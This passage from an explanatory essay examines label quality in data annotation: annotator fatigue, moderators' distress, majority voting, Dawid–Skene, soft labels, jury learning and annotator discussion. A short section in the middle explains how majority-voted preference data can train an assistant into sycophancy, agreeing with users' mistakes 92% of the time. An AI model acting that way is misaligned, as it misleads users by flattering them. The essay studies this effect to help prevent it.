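Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean they were paying less attention. All three became faster, with the typical time per tweet falling from about 20 seconds to under nine, but neither speed nor tweet length predicted disagreement. The most common disagreement was between "negative" and "neutral", a distinction that is often unclear in indirect or ironic political comments.

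Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time probably have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases alike. But nobody assigned the times at random. The students labelled the early batches close together and soon after training, while the later batches coincided with tests, deadlines and end-of-semester preparation. The long gaps may therefore reflect tiredness, competing work or a fading memory of the training discussions.

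The near-perfect agreement may also have come from the students talking to one another. All three reached the same tweet within a minute of one another 901 times, which would rarely happen if they were working separately. They may have arranged to work at the same time, perhaps in the same room, where they could have discussed the difficult tweets. The tool hid their labels from one another but couldn't prevent them from talking. If they did talk, the figure of 0.98 would partly measure hidden collaboration.

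The decline would have been easy to miss. Kappa over the whole project was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on a commonly used scale, so a requester who calculated it only at the end would have had no reason to look at the last three batches.

### When the material itself is distressing

People who label violent or abusive material may also be isolated outside work. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* describes earlier research in which moderators were reluctant to discuss their work with family and friends because they didn't want to burden them. Moderators report symptoms including anxiety, depression, intrusive memories of what they have seen and avoidance of anything that reminds them of it (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*).

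Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Almost a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and about a third scored at a level associated with clinical depression. On a 40-point distress scale, moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it less often. Those who worried about the confidentiality of the company's wellbeing services were also more distressed.

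These are correlations, and the cause could run in either direction. The survey asked about material that the moderators themselves found distressing, so someone already in a bad state might report seeing more of it. Moderation also isn't worse than other jobs for everyone, since half of the 89 participants who had moved from customer support said it had improved their wellbeing.

Other kinds of data work can be distressing too. Red-teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful material so that developers can fix it, have to invent the material as well as read it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes a 2024 talk at which four red-teamers from Meta asked the audience to "be kind to your red teams!" For *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025), people wrote neutral answers to questions on contentious topics, and every writer reported distress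 and a lack of motivation at some point. The project also needed some blatantly biased answers, and the writers found writing these cathartic and felt more motivated afterwards. This testimony comes from a single project, but it suggests that varying the work may help.

These findings concern the annotators' health and motivation, and the effect on their labels is harder to establish. Spence and DeMarco cite research in which moderators reported becoming desensitised and detached, and some volunteer moderators quit. Someone who reads hate speech every day might gradually come to see milder abuse as normal and stop marking it. If that person worked alone, the news site would see only a falling share of comments marked toxic, which could equally mean that its readers had become more polite.

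## Does adding more independent annotators solve the problem?

A second annotator who hadn't spent months reading hate speech might notice abuse that the first had stopped marking. Requesters therefore often have several people label the same comment separately and keep the majority answer. This works well when the annotators make different mistakes, but a vote can't correct a mistake they all make.

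### What a vote can correct

Suppose five annotators each label 80% of comments correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.9421

If five annotators are each 80% accurate and make errors independently, their majority vote is 94.2% accurate. Now suppose that all five mislabel the same 15% of comments, perhaps because they mistake sarcasm for abuse. To be 80% accurate overall, each must be correct on 0.80 / 0.85, or 94.1%, of the rest. If their other errors are independent, the vote is correct on 99.8% of the rest and wrong on the shared 15%, so its accuracy is 0.85 × 0.998, or 84.8%.

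| Annotators per comment | Accuracy of the vote, independent mistakes | Accuracy of the vote, shared mistake on 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 85.0% |

The vote can't get past 85%, however many people the site hires from the second group. The site can't distinguish the two groups by testing annotators one at a time, since everyone in both scores 80%.

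Most real tasks fall between these cases, because some comments are harder than others for everyone. Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out in *Don't Label Twice* that this shared difficulty reduces the benefit of voting. In the extreme case, where every annotator gets the same comments right and the same ones wrong, a vote is no more accurate than one annotator's label.

The benefit also shrinks with each extra label. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) predicted how an annotator would label the emotion in a line of dialogue, using other annotators' labels for the same line. On three datasets, the second of these labels improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

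When people give scores instead of categories, researchers usually average the scores. If ρ is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same items, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k scores as kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). *PainterBench* (2026), a drawing test for language models, uses this formula to decide how many people should rate each picture. In an earlier set of creativity ratings, ρ was 0.39. With that correlation, five raters are enough for a reliability of 0.75, but 0.9 would take 15. Reliability here means that another group of similar raters would produce similar averages, so the averages would still be reliable if all the raters mistook neatness for creativity.

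### Should the site label 3,000 comments or 1,000?

Suppose the news site can afford 3,000 labels. It could label 3,000 comments once each, with about 600 mistakes, or 1,000 comments three times each, with about 104 mistakes after voting. The better choice depends on what the labels are for.

To find the more accurate of two filters, the site should usually label more comments rather than collect more labels per comment. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, one label per comment gives the best chance of identifying the better of two classifiers. Suppose filter A is right 90% of the time, filter B is right 88% of the time, and they disagree on ten comments in every hundred. A is then right on six of those ten. A comes out ahead about 98% of the time when 3,000 comments are labelled once each, and about 94% of the time when 1,000 comments are labelled three times each. The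 second test has more accurate labels, but it contains only about 100 comments on which the filters disagree, compared with about 300 in the first.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document in a set once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

The theorem assumes that each label comes from an annotator drawn at random from a large pool. If one person labelled all 3,000 comments, their systematic errors would affect the whole test. The theorem can also fail when label errors favour the worse classifier. Dorner and Hardt call this unusual, but it could easily happen if the people who misread a dialect word labelled both the test data and one filter's training data.

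For training, the answer depends more on label noise. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added errors to the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits. The more errors they added, the more it helped to relabel old examples instead of labelling new ones. Dorner and Hardt describe earlier research in which repeated labels worked better for some decision-tree models when the labels were very noisy, but new examples worked better for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise.

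A test that measures the range of opinion needs many more people per comment than one that measures only the majority view. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between two models, using patterns of disagreement from five real datasets, to find the smallest number of labels needed to show reliably that one model was better. On a dataset of toxic comments, scoring models by whether they matched the majority took 2,500 labels and worked best with one label per comment. Comparing the full split of opinion took only 1,000 labels but worked best with 120 people labelling each comment.

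That leaves only about eight comments, too few to represent everything a news site receives. The simulation's recommendation also depends on the statistic. For the same measure and number of labels, confidence intervals were narrowest with five people per comment. Pandita and colleagues didn't test their recommendations on newly collected labels. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, two of them, Korn and Welty (2026), recommend more broadly adding items when the aim is to match the majority and adding raters, often more than ten per item, when the range of opinion matters.

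Even these numbers may be too low if the same people label many items. A strict annotator is strict about every comment, so their labels are less informative than labels from many different people. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took this into account, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 for toxic comments and from 40 to 100 for the safety of chatbot conversations.

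A site can also stop asking for labels on a comment once enough people agree. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) simulated this with interview excerpts that each had at least 20 labels. Stopping early gave a better balance of cost and accuracy than using a fixed number of annotators, and needed an average of about 6.8 annotators per excerpt. In simulations for *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024), a similar rule let the same budget cover about 50% more images when labellers were accurate, and about 23% more when they were less accurate. But annotators who share a mistake also agree quickly. If the first three all call a sarcastic comment toxic, the site stops before asking a fourth, who might have disagreed.

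### Agreement beyond chance

Requesters often judge label quality by how frequently annotators agree, but raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators label the same 1,000 comments, and each marks 10% as toxic.

| | B says toxic | B says not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| A says toxic | 50 | 50 |
| A says not toxic | 50 | 850 |

They agree on 900 comments, or 90%. But two people who each marked a random 10% as toxic would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

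κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The figure is lower because B confirmed only half the comments that A called toxic. If each had marked half the comments as toxic, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. A low kappa can therefore be partly due to abuse being rare on the site.

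High agreement also doesn't mean that the labels are right. In the earlier example, two annotators with independent mistakes would agree on 68% of comments, while two who shared the sarcasm mistake would agree on about 91%. Annotators who shared the mistake would look much better to a requester, even though a vote among five of them is less accurate. Harvey and colleagues describe agreement as evidence of reliability, which means that a measurement can be repeated. They treat validity, which means that it measures the right thing, as a separate question that agreement can't settle.

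### Learning whom to trust

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. The Dawid–Skene algorithm, which the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, estimates each person's reliability without needing any correct answers:

1. Guess the true label of every comment, usually from the share of votes for each label.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with those guesses and make an error table. It shows how often the person says "toxic" when a comment is probably toxic, and how often they say it when the comment is probably harmless.
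3. Estimate the true labels again, giving more weight to people whose tables show fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the tables show that a careful annotator labels 95% of toxic comments and 5% of harmless ones as toxic, while two careless annotators each label 60% of toxic comments and 40% of harmless ones as toxic. The careful annotator calls a new comment toxic and the other two call it harmless. If toxic and harmless comments are equally common, the odds that it is toxic are (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.60)², or about 8.4 to 1. The careful annotator's label outweighs the other two combined, as the site would want.

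The algorithm assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed. When most annotators share a mistake, it can rate the one who is right as less reliable. Suppose five people label 1,000 comments. All five correctly label the 100 abusive comments and 800 of the harmless ones. The other 100 are harmless but contain a dialect word that four annotators mistake for an insult. The fifth speaks the dialect and marks these comments as harmless.

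The fifth annotator made no mistakes, and the other four made 100 each. But the algorithm first guesses that 200 comments are toxic. Judged against that guess, the fifth annotator misses half the toxic comments and the others make no mistakes. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to the fifth annotator's "harmless" labels, and repeating the steps only confirms this.

Cleanlab's *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators* describes a newer tool that can add a model's predictions to the annotators' votes, and reports that it is more accurate than majority voting or Dawid–Skene. But a model trained on these labels would probably also learn the mistake about the dialect word.

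To correct a shared mistake, the site needs information from outside the group. It could ask dialect speakers to label a small sample, then use those labels to check everyone's error table. *Efficient model performance evaluation using a combination of expert and crowd-sourced labels* proposes a statistical method for combining expert and crowd labels, which helps here only if the experts know something the crowd doesn't. The method's estimates of a model's performance are less biased than those from crowd labels alone and vary less than those from a few expert labels alone.

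### Is disagreement noise or information?

Dawid–Skene treats the fifth annotator as a faulty instrument. Munir and colleagues call this the "noisy sensor" fallacy and argue that it mistakes cultural differences for random error.

The review began with 30,897 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. A keyword search reduced these to about 3,000, screening titles and abstracts left 489, and reading the full texts left 346. Three of the researchers then grouped the findings by theme. The researchers conclude that majority voting suppresses minority views and typically favours a Western, white, male perspective. They also argue that measures such as kappa penalise real differences of opinion, and that accuracy scores hide how poorly a model serves people who were outvoted. They recommend keeping the full distribution of labels and asking annotators for their reasons.

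The review shows that many researchers share these concerns, but it doesn't estimate how often voting produces an unfair label. The choice of papers may also have affected its conclusions. More than half came from two conferences on how people use computers. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, supplied more than half the original records but only 18 of the papers reviewed, partly because the researchers applied a stricter keyword filter to its records. They say that work at NeurIPS often treats disagreement as noise.

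Other evidence suggests that majority labels can hide a lot of disagreement. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites research on a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same classifier scored 0.73 once the test properly counted labels from people outside the majority, because no single answer could match people who disagreed with one another.

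The main objection is that many tasks do have right answers, and many differences between annotators come from carelessness. Harvey and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a tree labelled as a strawberry, which is wrong whatever the species of tree. If a distracted annotator marks "thanks, great article" as toxic, preserving that label as a minority view would make the toxicity filter worse.

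*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) treats differences between labels as a mixture of real human variation and error, so both sides can be right about the same dataset. But Deng and colleagues say there is no easy way to tell whether someone chose a label by mistake or because they saw the text differently.

### Telling carelessness from a different view

One method is to include control questions with obvious answers. Deng and colleagues describe a language dataset whose makers discarded data from people who got such questions wrong. This catches inattentive annotators, but the requester decides which answers are obvious. If the site used a comment with the dialect word as a control question, it would exclude the annotator who read it correctly.

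Repeated questions can reveal carelessness too, but consistent people may still be wrong, so the site also has to look at where annotators disagree. Suppose 20 annotators label comments containing the dialect word, and five of them speak the dialect. If four of those five call the comments harmless but only three of the other 15 do, carelessness probably isn't the reason, especially if the two groups agree about everything else. *Who and What?* (2026) looks for such patterns by studying the characteristics of annotators and texts together. It supports collecting many labels per item but acknowledges that poorer research groups may not be able to afford them. It suggests spending the money on the kinds of item where these patterns appear.

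A different rating method can distinguish an annotator's uncertainty from disagreement between annotators. In *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, Chen (2023) had annotators mark a range on a scale instead of a single point. The scale also showed items they had already rated, for comparison. A wide range means the annotator is unsure, while two narrow ranges that don't overlap mean that two annotators are fairly sure but disagree. Chen then added context when annotators were unsure and had them discuss the item when they disagreed.

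*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model that divides variation in labels into four parts: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's bias, noise from the situation, and how a particular annotator relates to a particular item. It also includes a test of whether a task is better described by one shared truth, as in spotting a bus, or by a separate truth for each person.

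A statistical pattern still isn't enough to determine which group the site should follow. When dialect speakers consistently find a word harmless, their knowledge of its meaning is a good reason to trust them. But a group may also consistently find insults about another group harmless, and that consistency is no reason to accept its view.

### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to train on the split between annotators. If three of five people call a comment toxic, its label becomes 60% toxic and 40% not toxic, which is often called a soft label. The filter learns to predict the split instead of a single answer.

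Five people give only a rough estimate of that split. If 60% of all readers would call a comment toxic, exactly three of five randomly chosen readers will do so only about 35% of the time. A model can partly make up for this by learning from similar comments. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained models on a dataset with 100 labels per item, varying how many of those labels were used. About ten annotators per item gave 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in matching the split. Predicting which items would cause the most disagreement took between 20 and 50.

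Keeping separate votes also matters in preference data. In the earlier sycophancy example, raters preferred agreement with a user's mistake by 60 to 40, a reward gap of 0.41. If five such raters judge each pair, the majority will prefer agreement in about 68% of pairs. Training on all the individual votes keeps the gap at 0.41. Training on only the majority's choice increases it to about 0.77, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

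That difference can grow during training. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, with β at 5, the assistant in that example would agree with mistakes 92% of the time after training instead of 66%. Hiring more raters and taking their majority choice would widen the gap further. Having several raters per pair helps here only if the engineers keep their votes separate.

More preference data doesn't necessarily help either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a smaller starting set hardly improved its reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. The comparison was about the quality of the pairs, so it doesn't show whether several raters per pair would have been better than one.

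A soft label records how many people disagreed but not who they were. To keep that information, engineers can model each annotator separately, as Deng and colleagues did with numerical profiles. Their method improved predictions on six of eight datasets. It needs enough labels from each person, and people who label little may be left out. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) describes an earlier project that excluded annotators with few labels because modelling everyone took too much computing power. If few dialect speakers worked on the task, and each labelled only a handful of comments, excluding them could remove the view the method was meant to keep.

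### Jury learning

Jury learning predicts how a chosen group would vote by modeling each annotator. Gordon and colleagues trained their system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). In all, 17,280 people took part. The system combines a language model, which processes the comment, with the kind of software used to recommend films. It learns how each annotator tends to rate comments, partly from the ratings of similar people.

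The developer then fills 12 seats, for example with six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description from the annotators in the dataset, predicts every juror's rating, and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of those averages. The developer can also ask for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, or use different juries for different subjects.

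Predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicted the same rating for everyone. A version that used only people's demographic groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse 16 of the results. On average, the moderators gave non-white people 2.9 times the share they had in the original dataset, and non-binary people 31.5 times. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. They differed more often on comments that the original annotators had disagreed about.

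Munir and colleagues compared a jury with a standard classifier, so the 14% they present as the effect of changing who is on the jury also includes any effect of changing the software. The jury system was better at predicting ordinary average ratings, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41, so some verdicts would probably have changed even with a jury that matched the dataset. To measure the effect of the jury alone, researchers would have to run two different juries through the same system. The study also didn't test whether the new verdicts suited the moderators' communities better.

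Each juror is a model's prediction of how a real annotator would judge a comment, and the annotator never sees that comment. Using many juries reduces the effect of errors in predicting a few annotators, but not of an error that affects the predictions for most of them. If the system had learned too little about how dialect speakers read a word, adding more simulated dialect speakers to the jury wouldn't supply the missing knowledge.

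### Who chooses the jury?

The developer chooses the jury, and replacing one juror can change the outcome. Suppose the site hides a comment when its jury's average rating is at least 1. Dialect speakers would rate a certain comment 0, and everyone else would rate it 1.5. With four dialect speakers among the 12 jurors, the average is exactly 1 and the site hides the comment. With five, the average is 0.875 and the comment stays up.

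An ordinary majority vote also gives some groups more influence than others, but the people running the site may never notice, because the proportions depend on who happened to take the work. With jury learning, someone has to choose the proportions openly. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try different ones. Readers could then see that dialect speakers had four seats and ask for a fifth.

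A developer who chooses jurors openly could still leave out a relevant group, or choose racist jurors and get a racist filter. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a company might blame unpopular decisions on a jury it had picked itself. The system also needs personal details about annotators, such as their politics or sexual orientation, which could leak.

In an American court, the two sides argue over who should sit on the jury, and the jurors discuss the case before they decide. Jury learning, as Gordon and colleagues built it, includes neither step. They suggest that the people affected could help choose the jury's makeup, but predicted jurors can't hear each other's reasons and change their minds.

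## Do annotators label better after talking to each other?

Unlike predicted jurors, real annotators can listen to one another's reasons and change their labels. If only one of the news site's 20 annotators recognises "another triumph for our genius mayor" as a harmless joke, that label gets one vote, however good the reason for it. In a discussion, that annotator might persuade the other 19, but so might a confident colleague with a bad reason. Deliberation, or structured discussion before labels are final, therefore helps only if good reasons persuade annotators more often than bad ones do.

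### Three ways to arrange a discussion

- Live talk. Two or more annotators label a comment privately, then see each other's labels and discuss them. Each then submits a final label, which doesn't have to match the other person's.
- Written exchange. An annotator labels a comment and writes down a reason. Someone who later chooses a different label reads that reason and decides whether to switch. The two never have to be online at the same time.
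- Discussion of disputed cases. Everyone labels the same batch privately, and the requester picks out the comments with conflicting labels. Annotators explain their choices in writing or at a meeting. They then agree on a label, or the requester rewrites the guideline that caused the conflict.

In all three, annotators first label privately. Otherwise, the second speaker may repeat the first, and nobody can tell later what the discussion changed.

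### Two minutes in a chat room

In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) tested live discussion between workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker did six short tasks, four alone and two with a partner. The researchers randomly assigned workers to start either with the partnered tasks or alone. Workers didn't know the order in advance, so those who disliked chatting couldn't pick a group to avoid it. In a partnered task, both workers answered privately, then saw each other's answers in a chat room and had two minutes to talk before submitting final ones. The job paid 60 cents, plus ten cents for each correct final answer.

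The experiment covered three tasks. In the first, 388 people used a table of breed features to decide whether a dog was a Siberian husky or a malamute. In the second, 382 people typed out licence plates from photographs. In the third, 250 people transcribed about five seconds of speech.

On the first two tasks, workers who talked made significantly fewer errors than those who worked alone, for all three kinds of work. Majority votes on the dog labels were wrong for about 20% of the images when workers worked alone and about 10% when they had talked.

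Talking can correct a mistake that a vote can't. Suppose only 40% of annotators recognise a certain comment as sarcasm. A large vote will almost certainly get it wrong. If the site pairs annotators at random, both will be right in 16% of pairs, both wrong in 36%, and the other 48% will disagree. Suppose each pair that disagrees talks until one person gives way.

| How often the person who is right prevails | Annotators who are right afterwards | Would a large vote now be right? |
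|---|---|---|
| 80% | 54% | Yes |
| 50% | 40% | No |
| 30% | 30% | No |

The vote is correct when the person who is right wins more than about 71% of the disagreements. Agreement within pairs rises from 52% to 100% in every row, including the one where accuracy falls.

In Ho and Yin's experiment, some of the improvement might have come from people trying harder because a partner would see their answer. Before talking, workers who expected a partner spent longer on the dogs than lone workers did (21 seconds against 16). But their answers at that stage were significantly better than those of lone workers only for the speech clips, whereas their answers improved after talking for all three kinds of work. In the chat logs, people shared things their partner had missed. One worker noticed that a speaker pronounced "was" with a "v", so the word "vinning" was probably "winning".

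The comparison doesn't separate the effect of talking from the effect of a second look, because workers who talked could revisit their answers and lone workers answered only once. Some people might have corrected a mistyped licence plate without any conversation.

### Do people do better alone afterwards?

After the partnered tasks, workers did four more alone. They did no better on these than people who hadn't yet talked to anyone. Ho and Yin wondered whether the new tasks were too different from the ones the pairs had discussed, or whether people needed an expert to tell them the answer. They ran three more experiments, in which people judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as protein.

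| Later questions | Expert explanation after each discussion? | Workers | Better alone afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same topics | No | 386 | No (p = 0.844) |
| Chosen at random | Yes | 432 | No (p = 0.384) |
| On the same topics | Yes | 334 | Yes (p = 0.019) |

(The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if talking had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.)

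A follow-up with 494 workers gave the expert explanations to the lone workers as well. On the later questions, those who had only read explanations had an error rate of 22.7%, compared with 27.3% for those who had also talked. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.093), but it gives no sign that talking added anything to the explanations.

Judging from the chat logs, this may be because pairs worked out specific comparisons rather than general rules. A pair might work out that peanut butter has more protein than banana, which doesn't settle whether it has more than cream cheese, whereas the expert explanation gave the general rule that nuts are a good source of protein. Two conversations of two minutes are also very little practice, so the result doesn't rule out learning over months. But a news site shouldn't expect a short chat about one sarcastic comment to improve its annotators' judgement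 of the next.

### Exchanging written reasons

Live discussion requires two people to be available at the same time. Ho and Yin had workers wait up to three minutes for a partner, then offered them five cents to keep waiting. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) avoids the wait by storing arguments for later workers to read. Its workflow has three steps: Assess (give an answer), Justify (write a reason) and Reconsider (read an argument for the opposite answer, then keep or change the original answer).

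The workers had to decide whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. The rules were unintuitive: holding national office counted as living in the country, but working in a city didn't count as living there. A sentence about "Bush and his secretary of state" and the United States therefore qualified, although it didn't say where anyone lived.

Workers who only assessed were right 59% of the time. Those who went through all three steps were right 71% of the time, up from 66% before they reconsidered. More than half of the gain may have come from having to write a reason, though Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out that different kinds of people completed the two versions. The opposing arguments came from the most accurate workers in an earlier run, and a requester who doesn't know the right answers can't select arguments that way.

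In an early prototype, bad arguments moved almost as many people away from a right answer as good arguments moved towards one. Drapeau and colleagues responded by keeping only workers whose written reasons scored as complex on a readability formula. These workers were right 78% of the time after reconsidering. The filter worked on this task, but on the news site it might exclude a dialect speaker whose reason is short and correct.

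The researchers then compared the full workflow with spending the same money on more answers, at five cents per step. With the filter, MicroTalk reached 84% accuracy. A majority vote reached 58%, and a method that weighted workers by their estimated reliability, as Dawid–Skene does, reached 64%. Voting stopped improving after three or four workers because the majority was wrong on many questions. MicroTalk took longer, with a median of 25 minutes for 20 sentences compared with 15 minutes.

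The test used only those 20 sentences, so the difference between 84% and 64% is about four sentences. Drapeau and colleagues also chose sentences that earlier workers found especially difficult. Discussion would improve accuracy much less on easy comments, where most annotators start out right.

Workers can't question a stored argument, which may make it less persuasive. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) had workers argue live over several turns instead. On the same kind of task, *Cicero* reports that individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier argument systems. In a word-guessing task with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Both tasks had a right answer that a good argument could point to, which isn't always the case when labeling toxicity.

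### Discussing only the disputed cases

If annotators already agree on most comments, a site can save money by having them discuss only the rest. The disagreements can also show where the guidelines are unclear. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out that writing complete guidelines is often too costly, even for concepts that seem simple, and that screening out "poor" workers doesn't help when honest people interpret a vague rule differently.

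Workers using Revolt vote on each item and explain their votes on the disputed ones. They then read one another's explanations and sort the ambiguous items into categories. On the news site, one category might be "sarcasm about politicians". An editor could decide how to label the whole category and change that decision later without buying new labels. Revolt produced good labels in experiments without detailed guidelines, but at a higher initial cost than ordinary labelling. The collaborative version was more accurate and cheaper than a version in which workers didn't see each other's explanations.

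Another option is to clarify the guidelines first and then have annotators work separately. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency* (2026), annotators labelled about 50 pilot examples and asked questions, and the researchers revised the guidelines. Five people then labelled each example independently. This gives some of the benefit of discussion while keeping the final labels independent enough to combine.

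The paper argues that the remaining disagreements were real differences of opinion, because all five annotators gave different labels in only about 1% of cases. That figure is weak evidence, because a guideline that was unclear about sarcasm, for example, would probably split the annotators between only two labels.

### Discussion in working projects

Projects outside the laboratory tend to introduce discussion along with training, better definitions and practice. Agreement usually rises, but it is hard to tell which change caused it.

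Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, had seven annotators in the United States label 11,973 news comments for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and moral outrage. The annotators attended three 90-minute training sessions, where they labelled examples separately and then discussed their differences. The researchers revised the definitions during training and finalized them when it ended. Each group then met a researcher online every week to discuss difficult comments.

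The project's annotators agreed with each other more than those of an earlier dataset of similar size, which crowdworkers had labelled from a template with no way to give feedback. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.248 higher on average. The difference was largest for curiosity, where alpha was 0.625, compared with 0.193 in the earlier dataset.

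This wasn't a randomised comparison. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues interviewed their annotators before hiring them, paid them by the hour, and used a model to select comments likely to show the qualities they wanted. Clearer definitions can also raise agreement. In the first pilot study, alphas for isolated crowdworkers ranged from 0.09 to 0.25. After the researchers refined the definitions, alphas in a second pilot ranged from 0.12 to 0.43, although the workers still didn't discuss the task.

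The annotators' feedback gives better evidence of what the meetings contributed. Several said that hearing colleagues' reasoning helped them with difficult comments. New problems with the definitions also kept appearing weeks into the work, and one training session could not have resolved those. But the method took weeks of a skilled professional's time, and none of the annotators identified as politically centrist or right of centre. A group like that could agree closely on which political comments express outrage and still read them differently from many of the people who wrote them.

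The effect of discussion is even harder to separate from that of other changes in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025). Six annotators labelled social media sentences for ableism (prejudice against disabled people) directed at autistic people. After each round, they discussed the sentences they had disagreed on most. Agreement rose from −0.3, which is worse than chance, to a moderate level. But the researchers also changed the labels between rounds, for instance by adding an "unrelated" category and later dropping the distinction between implicit and explicit ableism. Each round also used new sentences, and no group used the new labels without discussion.

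Still, the discussions revealed problems that scores alone would not have shown. Annotators disagreed about a post saying that someone had "a bad Autism Speaks race", because they didn't know which event it meant or what the writer thought of the organisation, which many autistic activists criticise. They couldn't settle this by talking to each other, because they needed to see the conversation around the post.

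A single meeting may be enough to improve consistency. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), Lequeu, Labat and colleagues hired five political science graduates to divide contributions to a French public consultation into separate points. A third of the way through, four of them met to discuss difficulties and compare contributions that two annotators had divided very differently. The fifth received a written report.

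The researchers measured disagreement by sliding a window of 15 tokens along each text and checking how often two annotators had placed different numbers of boundaries inside it. Average disagreement fell from 0.10 before the meeting to 0.08 after it. The F1 score for matching whole segments rose from 0.69 to 0.80. Annotators also had to classify segments as statements, justifications or proposed solutions, and their average agreement rose only from 0.64 to 0.66.

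Lequeu and colleagues credit the meeting for the change, but everyone attended or read the report, so there is no comparison group. Each annotator earned €300 at €25 an hour, which implies about 12 hours of work and four hours of practice before the meeting. Practice alone could explain some of the change. A site could test this cheaply by delaying the meeting for half its annotators.

### When people agree for the wrong reason

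Suppose the news site's team leader opens a meeting by saying that the joke about the mayor is clearly abuse. An annotator who read it as harmless might change their label because the team leader noticed something they missed, or because the team leader approves their work. Either way, the site records one more vote for "toxic". Equals can also defer to whoever is more confident, argues more fluently or won't give way. If everyone adopts that person's mistake, a vote can't correct it.

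Drapeau and colleagues found that workers changed their answer 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument, and 46% of the time after reading one written by the researchers. The share of changes that ended in the right answer was about the same in both cases. Overall accuracy was higher with the researchers' arguments (80% against 71%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. On a task where most changes were mistakes, more persuasive arguments would have lowered accuracy.

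Rizvi's annotators also felt less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of others, and tended to choose "unrelated" instead. Half of them had privately labelled certain sentences as ableist but not specifically anti-autistic. When they labelled together, the groups called all of those sentences explicitly anti-autistic.

The annotators may have changed their labels because they learned from the discussion. In one case, after discussing the assumption that there is one normal kind of brain, they found a sentence describing autistic children's responses as "atypical" more ableist than they had first thought. But people may also hesitate to defend a sentence when doing so could make them look prejudiced. The final labels would be the same either way, so we can't tell from them which happened. One annotator was also a researcher on the project, and the others may have given that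 person's opinion extra weight.

### Separating learning from conformity

A site can check whether discussion makes labels more accurate by keeping the private labels from before the meeting and counting the changes in each direction. Suppose annotators change 40 labels after a meeting, and people who know the dialect then judge all 40 comments without seeing either label. If 30 changes went from wrong to right and ten from right to wrong, the discussion corrected 20 more labels than it spoiled. If the split was 20 to 20, the meeting produced agreement without improving accuracy. A site that stored only the final labels couldn't tell which had happened.

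A final agreement score can be misleading. In *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of conversations about chess puzzles, twelve trainee annotators matched a set of reference labels 65.4% of the time on average. After they looked at the reference and revised their answers, the figure rose to 92.3%. The paper warns against treating the second figure as independent agreement, since it measures how far people changed their answers after seeing the reference. The same caution applies to agreement measured after a team leader has announced the right label.

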